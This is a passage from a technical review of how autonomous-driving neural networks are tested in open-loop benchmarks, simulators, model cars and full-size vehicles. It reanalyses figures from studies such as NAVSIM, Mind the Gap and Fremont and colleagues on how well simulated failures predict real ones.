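NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either mistake reduces the whole score to 0. EP measures progress along the route, TTC measures the safety margin before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress gets a score of (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.92.

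The researchers also removed scenes in which keeping a constant speed and heading already scored above 80%. This cut the average score of that trivial strategy from 79% to 22%. A network that received only the car's motion and a navigation command then scored 66%, compared with 84% for a network using cameras and 95% for the human drivers. The score without camera input is still uncomfortably high, but it is no longer comparable to that of the camera networks.

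Dauner and colleagues checked the score against closed-loop driving by running 151 planners in nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded traffic. For every type of planner, NAVSIM's score correlated better with the closed-loop results than a displacement-based score did. However, the closed-loop results were themselves simulated, without camera images. The planners instead received the true positions of the road and the other vehicles, so the comparison leaves out perception errors, which are a large part of how a camera-based driving DNN can fail.

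### Adding views from beside the recorded path

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a test of recovery. Their method, the basis of NAVSIM's second version, first scores a four-second plan from a real recording, much as before. The network then plans again from images of the scene four seconds later, as seen from several positions near the human driver's path. The researchers render these images in advance with Gaussian splatting, at positions spaced five metres apart along the road and half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on each side.

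The second score gives the most weight to the views closest to where the first plan ended. If that endpoint is *x̂*, and a view from position *xᵢ* leads to a plan with score *sᵢ*, the combined score is

$$s = s_{\mathrm{first}}\times\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat{x}\rVert^{2}}{2\sigma^{2}}\right)$$

with σ² set to 0.1. Suppose a first plan scores 0.9 and ends between two views, 10 centimetres from one and 40 centimetres from the other. The nearer view gets about 68% of the weight. If the network scores 0.9 from there but drives off the road from the other view, the second stage gives 0.61 and the combined score is 0.55. A test on the original recording alone would have given 0.9.

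Across 83 planners, the combined score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Predicting a planner's closed-loop score from the combined score instead of the single-stage score would reduce the typical error from about 56% to 46% of the spread between planners. The method needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in an eight-second closed-loop run, but reconstructing each scene first takes one to two hours.

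These planners also received true positions instead of images, so the correlation does not measure the quality of the rendered views. Cao and colleagues checked that separately with a camera network trained only on real images. Its average planning score was 62.3 on the real images, 61.0 on renderings from the same positions, and 44.2 on renderings from displaced positions. The network labeled the road and vehicles almost equally well in both sets of renderings, which suggests that the change of position caused most of the drop and the rendering caused little of it. The researchers do not claim any correlation with driving on real roads.

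The method still does not close the loop. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that the network receives only views prepared near the human's path, never one produced by its own plan. The views are five metres apart along the road, so the nearest one may also be ahead of or behind the plan's endpoint.

### When the correlation holds

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for methods scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. For the eight methods with complete results, NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving scores in CARLA. For displacement error, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven methods, but the figures in its table give −0.14. A good error measure would have a correlation close to −1, so displacement error predicts driving scores poorly on either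 figure.

With only eight methods, one outlier can noticeably change the correlation. SafeDrive, a method designed to avoid collisions, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the version of the driving score they used records slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the methods that overtook it in CARLA, so its drop remains unexplained. Another weakness, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a method may use different training data for each benchmark, in which case its two scores come from different networks with the same design.

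Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, avoided this problem by running the same trained networks on NAVSIM and in three closed-loop simulators, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. All three simulators reconstruct scenes from real drives. One of the networks comes from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people use in their own cars, and Lao Siji is a retrained version of it. Higher scores are better in every column:

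| Network | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage (trained in AlpaSim) | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji (trained in AlpaSim) | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

These figures give a rank correlation between NAVSIM and closed-loop scores of −0.6 for AlpaSim, 0.3 for HUGSIM and 0.1 for Odyssey. Much of the mismatch comes from the two networks that had trained on their own driving in AlpaSim. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.8 for HUGSIM and Odyssey but stays slightly negative for AlpaSim, and the four remaining networks are too few for a firm conclusion. NAVSIM's original score seems to miss much of what closed-loop training adds, probably because the test never requires a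 network to recover from its own mistakes. The openpilot network accepts no route and cannot turn at junctions, so its low scores do not show that it keeps a lane badly.

The software between the network and the car can also change the result. When Gao and colleagues passed Lao Siji's planned path straight to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes because the controller tried to meet impossible braking demands by steering. Scoring the path offline would not reveal these spins. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) notes that gains in score can reverse when a car executes its plans differently.

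Offline scores predict closed-loop results better when the networks being compared are larger and smaller versions of one design than when they were trained in different ways. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), closed-loop failures fell steadily as one family of networks was trained with more computation, and offline measures improved similarly. The failures presumably occurred in simulation, since testing every version on real roads would have been slow and dangerous.

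### A network that drivers use on the road

The company comma.ai, which develops openpilot, ran the clearest test of how the training method affects this comparison. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a driver-assistance network. The first learned only from recordings of human driving. The other two learned from their own driving in simulators made from real recordings. One simulator used depth estimates to shift recorded images to the car's new position. The other used a world model, a network that generates the next image from the previous images and the car's movement.

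The researchers measured each version's offline error on 1,500 recorded segments kept out of the training data. They then had each version drive in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with simple computer graphics, to test whether the car settled in its lane after starting slightly off position and whether it could complete a lane change. For the two versions trained in simulators, they also collected about two months of road data from 500 openpilot users.

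| | Human recordings only | Shifted images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline error (MAE of the planned path) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| MetaDrive lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| MetaDrive lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Road trips | None reported | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of distance with the system switched on | None reported | 48.1% | 52.5% |

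The network with the lowest offline error failed 31 of its 44 simulated tests. The version trained on shifted images had an offline error only 2% higher and passed them all. An engineer who used offline error to choose a network for closed-loop testing would have picked the one that drove worst. A likely explanation for the failures is that human recordings contain few examples of a car returning to its lane. MetaDrive's artificial images cannot be the whole reason, because the other two versions received the same kind of images and passed almost every test.

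The road results cannot confirm that explanation, because Goff and colleagues report none for the network that failed. They also measured how much drivers used the system, not how often it left its lane. The world-model version was switched on for a larger share of the distance despite its higher offline error and its one failed lane change, but that could reflect which roads people drove or when they chose to steer themselves. The figures show that both versions trained in simulators were usable on real roads with a human driver ready to take over, but not whether the 31 failures in MetaDrive would have happened there too.

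## Whether failures in simulation recur on a physical car

To find out whether simulated failures recur in reality, researchers have to run each test in both settings and compare the outcomes. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues did this for 321 tests of a Donkey Car, a small model car, and its digital twin. When they corrupted the camera images, the physical car failed about 91% of the tests that the simulated car failed. But the physical car also failed 29% of the tests that the simulated car passed. In a smaller experiment with a full-size car, repeated runs of the same test had different outcomes.

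### Driving the model car and its twin

Stocco and colleagues tested three network designs that steer from camera images: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch (a simple convolutional network). They trained two copies of each design, one on 30 laps a person had driven in the simulator and the other on 30 laps a person had driven on the real track. Each of the six copies then drove 50 laps in the setting it was trained in without leaving the track.

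The physical car drove differently from the simulated one even on these ordinary laps. The distributions of steering angles did not differ significantly between the two settings, but the car's position on the track differed for all three designs. The effect was large for Chauffeur, small for DAVE-2 and negligible for Epoch. The physical car's path was less smooth, with sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier and that the physical steering responds with a delay that is missing from the simulator. The distributions of steering angles could still match because they ignore the order of the angles, so a car that makes each correction slightly too late can have the same distribution as one that makes it on time.

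The researchers trained a network to estimate the physical car's position from images. For training data, they drove the simulated car along five paths between one edge of the track and the other, which gave them 5,362 images with known positions. They then used CycleGAN to make these images look like the real track. To test the network, they placed the physical car by hand at the same five distances from the centre and collected 6,638 images. The estimates were off by 2.34 centimetres on average.

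This is accurate enough to compare paths, but less reassuring near the failure limit of 26 centimetres from the centre. The outermost positions in the training and test images were about 23 centimetres out, short of the limit by roughly the average error. A run that barely crossed the limit, or barely stayed inside it, could therefore have been misclassified, though a car that left the track completely would be hard to misjudge.

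In their main tests, Stocco and colleagues corrupted the camera images while the car drove one lap. They used 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and artificial fog, each at five strengths, which made 95 tests for each network design. They added 12 tests per design with adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to push the steering to one side. They ran each test once in each setting, for a total of 642 runs.

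The table shows the results for the corrupted images. A car could complete the lap without leaving the track, leave the track but return and finish, or leave the track and not return.

| Network | Setting | Stayed on the track | Left and recovered | Left for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 38 | 16 | 41 |
| DAVE-2 | Physical | 29 | 9 | 57 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 32 | 17 | 46 |
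| Chauffeur | Physical | 27 | 2 | 66 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 18 | 12 | 65 |
| Epoch | Physical | 23 | 4 | 68 |

Counting both kinds of departure, the simulated car failed 197 of the 285 tests and the physical car failed 206. The difference is only nine tests, and Epoch failed less often on the physical car (72 times, against 77), although Stocco and colleagues conclude that corrupted images cause more failures in the real world. Recovery after a departure differed more clearly. The simulated car recovered in 45 of its 197 failures, and the physical car in only 15 of its 206.

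### Matching the outcomes test by test

DAVE-2 failed 57 of its 95 tests in simulation and 66 on the physical car, but these totals do not show how many tests failed in both settings. With only 95 tests, at least 28 must have failed in both, and as many as 57 could have. Therefore, anywhere from 49% to 100% of DAVE-2's simulated failures could have recurred on the physical car.

Stocco and colleagues report how the physical car did on the 86 tests that the simulated car passed. It passed 61, left the track and recovered in 4, and left it without recovering in 21. They don't give the same breakdown for the tests that the simulated car failed, but it follows from the totals. The physical car passed 79 tests altogether, so it must have passed 18 that the simulated car failed.

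| | Physical car passed | Physical car failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated car passed** | 61 | 25 |
| **Simulated car failed** | 18 | 181 |

The earlier table lists 88 simulated passes instead of 86, and the article does not explain why. The discrepancy could change these figures by only one or two tests.

On these figures, 181 of the 199 simulated failures (91%) recurred on the physical car, and simulation exposed 88% of the 206 physical failures. The 91% is less impressive because the physical car failed 72% of all the tests. The simulated result was still informative, since the physical car failed only 29% of the tests that the simulated car had passed. Some of the agreement probably came easily, because the strongest corruptions are likely to make a network fail in any setting. Milder tests could have a much lower recurrence rate.

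DAVE-2 accounted for most of the tests that passed in simulation but failed on the physical car. It failed 16 of the 37 tests it had passed in simulation (43%), compared with 8 of 30 for Chauffeur (27%) and 1 of 19 for Epoch (5%). DAVE-2 also performed best in the simulator, so an engineer who looked only at simulated results would have trusted it most.

Stocco and colleagues describe the agreement between simulation and the physical car as nearly 60%, based on severity scores. These scores depend on whether the car recovered and on which of five sections of the track it first left, so two runs that both ended off the track, but in neighbouring sections, counted as a mismatch. The scores matched in 165 of the 285 tests (58%), while the physical car did worse in 76 and the simulated car in 44. The two settings agreed on pass or fail in 242 tests (85%), compared with about 59% expected by chance.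 The 85% figure is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a network can cope with a condition, and the 58% figure to one who wants to reproduce a particular failure.

### Which corruptions the simulator underestimated

Adding up the three network designs shows where the simulated and physical results differed most:

| Corruption | Tests | Simulated failures | Physical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
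| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |

At least 21 of the 25 cases of false confidence, where a design passed a test in simulation but failed it on the physical car, involved blur or changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. This minimum comes from comparing each design's failure counts in the two settings. For example, DAVE-2 failed 14 of the 15 brightness, contrast and saturation tests on the physical car but only 8 in simulation, so it must have passed at least 6 of them only in simulation.

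One plausible reason is that the physical car's images already had some of these problems before the artificial corruption was added, because a real camera's images blur when the car moves and the light in a room changes. The simulated images were clean. Stocco and colleagues list changes in lighting among the real effects that their simulator lacked, but they did not test whether adding them would produce the missing failures.

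The weather tests show only how the networks responded to altered images. The researchers added the rain and snow to the camera images, so the track stayed dry. Real snow would also have reduced the tyres' grip, another effect that the simulator could have modelled inaccurately.

Adversarial changes had the opposite effect. The simulated car failed 32 of the 36 tests, and the physical car failed 22 of those 32 and no others. The other ten simulated failures were false alarms, including all eight of Chauffeur's. Stocco and colleagues conclude that engineers can run this kind of test in simulation alone. The results support this only if the engineers can tolerate many false alarms, and the absence of false confidence is weak evidence because only four tests passed in simulation. The simulated and physical cars also received different adversarial changes, because the researchers calculated each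 change from the images on which the network had trained.

### Two trained copies of each network

The networks in the two settings had the same design but were trained on different images. A mismatch between the simulated and physical results could therefore come from an inaccurate simulator, from training images that made one network better at handling blur, or from randomness in training that happened to produce a weaker network.

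A network trained only on real images might fail in the simulator because the images look unfamiliar, as may have happened to the networks that Ul Haq and colleagues tested in PreScan. Training a separate copy for each setting avoids this problem, but the experiment then shows only whether a network design has similar weaknesses in both settings. An engineer with a finished network usually wants to know whether that particular network will fail in both.

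Stocco and colleagues could have measured the effect of training by training two copies of the model on the same images and driving both in the same setting, where the reality gap could not explain any difference in results. They could also have repeated each test to measure ordinary variation between runs. Without these checks, it is unclear how many of the 43 mismatched results came from the simulator. In 2025, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco compared four test setups to separate some of the possible causes.

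### Using uncertainty to choose physical tests

Physical tests are slow, so Stocco and colleagues looked in the simulated runs for signs that a car that passed in simulation might fail on the real track. The network's uncertainty was useful for this, but the car's position in simulation was not. Like Aich and colleagues, they measured uncertainty by how much the predicted steering angle varied when the network processed the same image repeatedly, in their case 64 times.

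The rule they examined applies only to tests that the simulated car passed. An engineer runs a test on the physical car if the network's uncertainty in simulation was above the median, and skips it otherwise. The researchers had already run every test on the physical car, so they could calculate what the rule would have missed:

| Uncertainty in simulation | Physical car passed | Physical car failed |
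|---|---|---|
| Above the median: run the physical test | 21 | 21 |
| Below the median: skip the physical test | 40 | 4 |

Half of the selected tests failed on the physical car, compared with 9% of the skipped ones. The rule would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures, while choosing half of the tests at random would have found about 12.

The rule missed 4 of the 21 failures in which the car left the track for good, or 19%. The article reports this as "just 5%" because it divides the 4 misses by all 86 tests, including the 61 that the physical car passed.

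The article also overstates the time saved. It reports 12.8 hours, but skipping 44 tests at five minutes each saves about 3.7 hours. The published hours match five minutes multiplied by the percentages of skipped tests (51, 50 and 53 for the three designs) instead of by the numbers of skipped tests.

A median threshold always divides the tests in half, however dangerous they are. An engineer who cannot accept four missed failures would need a lower threshold and more physical tests. Stocco and colleagues also applied the rule to the same tests they had used to calculate the median and to choose uncertainty as the warning sign. They did not check it on a new track or a new set of corruptions, where it might work less well. The rule also does not help with false alarms. If the engineer checked all the simulated failures on the physical car as well, the number of physical tests would fall only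 15%, from 285 to 241.

### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran paired tests with a Lincoln MKZ, an ordinary full-size car fitted with sensors and computer-controlled steering and brakes. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which uses deep neural networks to find obstacles in LiDAR data. Apollo does more of the driving than a driver-assistance system, but the test resembles one for emergency braking. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on.

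The researchers built a digital twin of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. They simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they stopped. A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so this threshold left 0.4 metres of clearance in front and more at the side. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe.

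They chose seven versions to repeat on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2). Three were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe runs (M1 to M3), and two were safe and had settings close only to those of other safe runs (S1 and S2).

| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
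|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs that repeated a simulated failure were unsafe (62.5%), and the car hit the dummy in the first run of F1. Fourteen of the 15 runs that repeated a simulated pass were safe (93.3%). Simulation therefore helped the researchers find dangerous tests, which was their main aim.

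The 62.5% is a very rough estimate. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 31% and 86%. The runs came from only two simulated failures, and in one of the unsafe runs the car was six centimetres inside the limit.

In repeated runs of F1, the car hit the dummy once, came too close once and stayed well clear twice. A team that had run F1 only once could have concluded either that the simulated failure was real or that it was a false alarm. The single runs in *Mind the Gap!* are open to the same doubt, although a model car on an empty track probably varies less from run to run.

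Some of the variation came from the test equipment. The platform could not start automatically, so someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore measured what had happened in four of the track runs and simulated each one five more times with the corrected timing. Averaged over a whole run, the simulated path was still between 3.5 and 6.4 times as far from the real path as the repeated simulations were from one another. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly account for a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues do not report whether the new simulations gave the same verdicts as the track runs.

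### The same verdict for different reasons

Fremont and colleagues replayed the data from the car and worked out a likely cause for each of the six unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first.

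Only the collision came from a perception failure, the kind that a neural network for detecting obstacles would cause. It was one of the two unsafe runs of F1, and the other came from a planning failure. At most one of these runs can have had the same cause as the simulated failure, unless that failure had several causes. A simulated failure can therefore seem to recur on the track when the car has failed in a new way. An engineer who fixed the planning fault would have made the simulated test pass without preventing the collision.

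The difference between the two success rates, 62.5% and 93.3%, can also mislead. If both rates held for all 1,294 simulated tests, the 2% that failed in simulation would produce unsafe track runs 62.5% of the time, and the 98% that passed would do so 6.7% of the time. About 7.8% of all track runs would then be unsafe, and only 16% of those would have failed in simulation. Most of the unsafe runs would come from tests that passed in simulation, because nearly all the tests passed.

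The true figure is probably better than 16%, because 10 of the 15 runs used tests the researchers chose because they were close to failing. But even if only 1% of simulated passes were unsafe on the track, simulation would have predicted just 56% of the unsafe runs. In *Mind the Gap!* it predicted 88%, largely because the simulated car failed most of its tests.

### Other track comparisons

Studies of the reality gap often use full-size vehicles but rarely report paired verdicts from simulation and the real world. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies in 2026 and found 76 that use a full-size vehicle. Only eight studies report how often a system passed, failed or had to hand back control, and three of those used a full-size vehicle. Another 22, including the one by Fremont and colleagues, report collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new collections of paired runs that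 give all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts.

Many track comparisons instead measure how closely a simulator can reproduce a drive. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes one in which engineers ran representative scenarios on a test track, then used data from the vehicle to adjust the simulated versions. According to the mapping, they compared measures such as speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. Adjusting the simulation makes the comparison fairer, because both cars then face the same situation. But the comparison then shows how well the simulator can reproduce a past drive, while engineers who rely on simulation to find failures need it to predict new ones.

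In *Empirical Simulation Validation*, Hungar, Temme and colleagues (2023) ran the same Level 4 driving software in a simulator and in a research vehicle on a proving ground. Any difference between the two therefore could not come from separate training, which was the main weakness of *Mind the Gap!*. Level 4 software drives without needing a human to take over, but only under certain conditions.

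*Heavy Vehicle Hardware-in-the-Loop Automatic Emergency Braking Simulation with Experimental Validation* describes a laboratory setup that connects real vehicle hardware to a simulated road, because staging near-crashes with real trucks is expensive and dangerous. The researchers checked the setup against an instrumented tractor-trailer. Such tests normally place an obstacle in front of the vehicle, so they can show that it brakes too late or not at all. They reveal little about unnecessary braking, which is also dangerous and mostly happens in situations that nobody thought to stage.

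These experiments involve systems with separate planning or braking software, or measure how closely two drives match. For end-to-end lane-keeping networks, much of the evidence comparing failures in simulation with failures on a physical car comes from the model car.

### What a model car can show about a road car

A model car's main advantage is that it can fail often. In Stocco and colleagues' tests with corrupted images alone, the car left the track without returning 191 times. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 285 runs would take 48 to 71 hours of track time.

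The simulated Donkey Car matched the physical model car in track, camera position and network designs, yet it passed 25 tests that the physical car failed. Matching these features does not guarantee the same results, and there is no obvious reason why it would on a road, where there is much more to match.

But the 91% and 29% are not estimates for a road car, partly because driving does not shrink evenly. The Donkey Car is one-sixteenth of full size and drove at up to 1.4 metres a second. In car lengths per second, that is equivalent to a road car at about 80 km/h, so the network had to react quickly. The forces on the tyres were much gentler. The sideways acceleration of a car in a bend is

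$$a = \frac{v^{2}}{r}$$

where *v* is its speed and *r* the radius of the bend. If the bend is 16 times larger, the car has to go only four times as fast to have the same sideways acceleration. In this respect the Donkey Car drove like a road car at about 20 km/h. A simulator could therefore model tyre grip badly and still match the Donkey Car's results, but fail to predict what a road car would do in a fast bend.

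The limit for a failure was also generous. The Donkey Car could stray 26 centimetres from the centre, which is 4.2 metres when scaled up by 16 to the size of a road car. Ul Haq and colleagues counted a simulated road car as failing at about one metre. A road car that drifted 4.2 metres could already have hit oncoming traffic. With a stricter limit, both the simulated and the physical Donkey Car would have failed more tests, and the agreement between them could have gone up or down.

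Stocco and colleagues argue that a scaled car keeps important features of real driving, and cite earlier work that compared several small vehicles. That is a good reason to compare test methods, such as the rule based on uncertainty, on a scaled car before trying the best of them on a full-size one. To learn whether failure rates carry over to full-size cars, researchers would have to run the same tests on cars of both sizes. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only one study of whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

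## Whether camera images or vehicle motion cause the differences

The mismatches found in 2022 between simulated and physical Donkey Cars could have come from their images, their motion or the separate training of their networks. In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues used the same driving system throughout and replaced the simulated parts of the test with real ones in stages. For a camera network in one scenario, they found clear evidence that the images determined the outcome. Most of their other results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. All the results come from a slow model car whose tyres were never close to losing grip.

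### Four combinations of car and simulator

The study ran a Donkey Car and its digital twin in four setups:

| Setup | Camera images or LiDAR scans | Motion of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation (software-in-the-loop) | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual obstacles blended in | Real |
| Fully real | Real | Real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, the physical car drives across a real floor while its driving system receives only simulated images. A motion-capture system measures the car's position 100 times a second. The simulator moves a virtual car to the same position and renders the view from there. The driving system turns that view into a command, which the physical car carries out.

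Mixed reality uses the same loop, but the simulator renders only the obstacles, which a program pastes over the live camera image. For the LiDAR data, the program keeps the shorter of the real and virtual distances at each point, so a virtual box hides the real wall behind it.

Vehicle-in-the-loop differs from full simulation only in the car's motion, and from a fully real run only in the sensor data. A complete comparison would also include real sensor data with simulated motion. That is impossible with live sensors, because a physical camera cannot capture the view from a simulated car's position.

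The names of these setups are not standardised. In the 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that "in-the-loop" labels do not specify which parts are real. They instead describe an experiment by six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, its motion, and the computer that runs the driving software. The 2025 study ran both driving systems on the same workstation in every setup and gave the LiDAR system an almost exact position each time. Computing delays and position errors can cause failures on a road, but they could not explain the differences between these setups.

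### The camera network and the LiDAR system

The camera system was a DAVE-2 network. The researchers trained it only on real images, nearly 180,000 of them, from 50 laps of their main test room during which the car followed its lane and moved aside for obstacles.

The LiDAR system used a depth sensor to produce a cloud of points, and a standard clustering algorithm grouped nearby points into obstacles. A planner chose a path around the obstacles, and separate software steered the car along it. The system had no neural network, so its failures can reveal problems with simulated sensor data but not how a DNN responds to those problems.

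The tests used three scenarios. In the easier one, two obstacles stood on straight stretches shortly after bends. In the harder one, the first obstacle stood on a bend and the second just after it, which left less time to react. The third took place in an unfamiliar room with a different track and floor colour, a more cluttered background, thinner lane markings and no centre line. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

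| System and scenario | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, harder | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR, harder | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| LiDAR, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

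The most informative results are the camera network's in the harder scenario, where it left the lane in all five simulated runs. It still failed every run when it steered a real car using simulated images, but it completed every run with live images. If the type of image made no difference, five failures against none would occur less than 1% of the time. The simulated failures were false alarms, probably because the network had never trained on simulated images.

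In the unfamiliar room, by contrast, the network completed all three simulated runs but left the lane in all three real ones, after covering 37% of the track on average. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator's unchanging scenery hid the effect of the new surroundings. They skipped the vehicle-in-the-loop runs here because they expected the room to affect mainly perception. That is plausible, but without those runs, the car's motion can't be ruled out as the cause.

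Mixed reality reproduced the three failures, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because only the obstacles in the network's images were virtual. The network was failing to follow a real track in a real room.

### What so few runs can show

In the harder scenario, the LiDAR system failed four of its eight real runs, with two collisions and two lane departures, and none of its eight simulated runs. If both settings had the same failure rate, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.08 by a two-sided Fisher's exact test. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, as is the 0.10 for the comparison of three runs with three in the unfamiliar room.

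Mixed reality and reality each produced four failures, but the exact match is partly luck. Even if both had a true failure rate of 50%, they would produce the same count in eight runs each only about 20% of the time. The failure locations are better evidence. In mixed reality, the car hit obstacles at the same place as in the real runs, whereas in the vehicle-in-the-loop runs it hit a different obstacle. However, the car covered 75% of the track on average in mixed reality and 62% in reality.

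More runs of the same scenarios would make these failure rates more precise, but they would not show how the simulator performs on other tracks. The study has only six combinations of driving system and scenario, and in three of them nothing failed in any setup, so the simulator only had to reproduce a pass. In the other three, full simulation and reality disagreed. Simulation produced five failures and the real runs produced seven, but no simulated failure matched one in the corresponding real runs. Agreement was much better in the 2022 experiments, probably in part because they used strong image corruptions.

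### Giving the LiDAR system the true obstacle positions

To remove perception errors, the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions and repeated the harder scenario eight times in simulation and eight times on the real car. The system did not fail in either setting. The average Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

The planner and the physical car could evidently complete the course when the obstacle positions were correct, so perception errors were probably necessary for the real failures. The shorter distance between the paths adds little support for this conclusion, because the 1.37 metres probably reflects the same four failures. The Fréchet distance matches the ends of the two paths, so it is large when one run stops at a crash and the other finishes the lap. In the easier scenario, where the LiDAR system always finished,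 the distance was only 0.31 metres.

The experiment does not rule out vehicle motion as a contributing cause. The researchers attribute the failures to obstacles that appeared late, and the true positions gave the planner more time as well as better information. After a late detection, a car that turns sharply might avoid an obstacle that a car with a wider turn would hit, so perception and motion would cause the failure together.

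The vehicle-in-the-loop runs are weak evidence for this. With simulated scans, the LiDAR system failed in two of eight runs when a real car was moving and in none in full simulation, but that difference could easily be chance. A better test would add realistic detection delays to the full simulation and check whether the simulated car then fails as often as the real one.

### Why large motion errors changed few verdicts

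The twin did not move like the physical car. To measure the difference, Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded the throttle and steering commands of real drives and replayed them in the simulator, and they ran matching braking tests:

| Measurement | Physical car | Simulated car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 2.87 m | 3.74 m | +30% |
| Radius of left turns | 1.79 m | 0.98 m | −45% |
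| Radius of right turns | 1.14 m | 0.98 m | −14% |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.16 m | −12% |

The simulated car turned equally sharply in both directions, while the real one turned much more widely to the left than to the right. The researchers suspect that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns. The article also reports that the simulated car's average speed was 70% lower than the real car's, which cannot be right if the simulated car travelled 30% further in the same three seconds.

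Replaying commands lets errors build up because nothing corrects them. If the same steering command produces a left turn with a radius of 0.98 metres in simulation and 1.79 metres in reality, then after one metre the simulated car has moved 47 centimetres sideways and the real car 27. But in closed-loop driving, the system issues a new command about every 50 milliseconds. At 0.6 metres a second, the car travels only 3 centimetres in that time, and the two positions differ by about 0.2 millimetres. The next command can then allow for the car's actual position and direction.

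The study's measurements fit this explanation. When a controller steered the simulated and real cars towards a series of points and could correct their course, their paths differed by only 7 to 13 centimetres on most routes and by 38 centimetres on sharp turns.

Feedback does not correct perception errors in the same way because the system calculates its corrections from the faulty data. If the LiDAR scan misses an obstacle, the planner keeps choosing paths through that obstacle until the sensor detects it.

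Feedback also cannot make a car turn more sharply than its steering allows. If avoiding an obstacle requires a tighter left turn than the real car can make, the real car will fail a test that the simulated car may pass. The main track had five right bends and only two left ones, so the simulator's largest steering error, which was in left turns, had few opportunities to change whether a test passed or failed.

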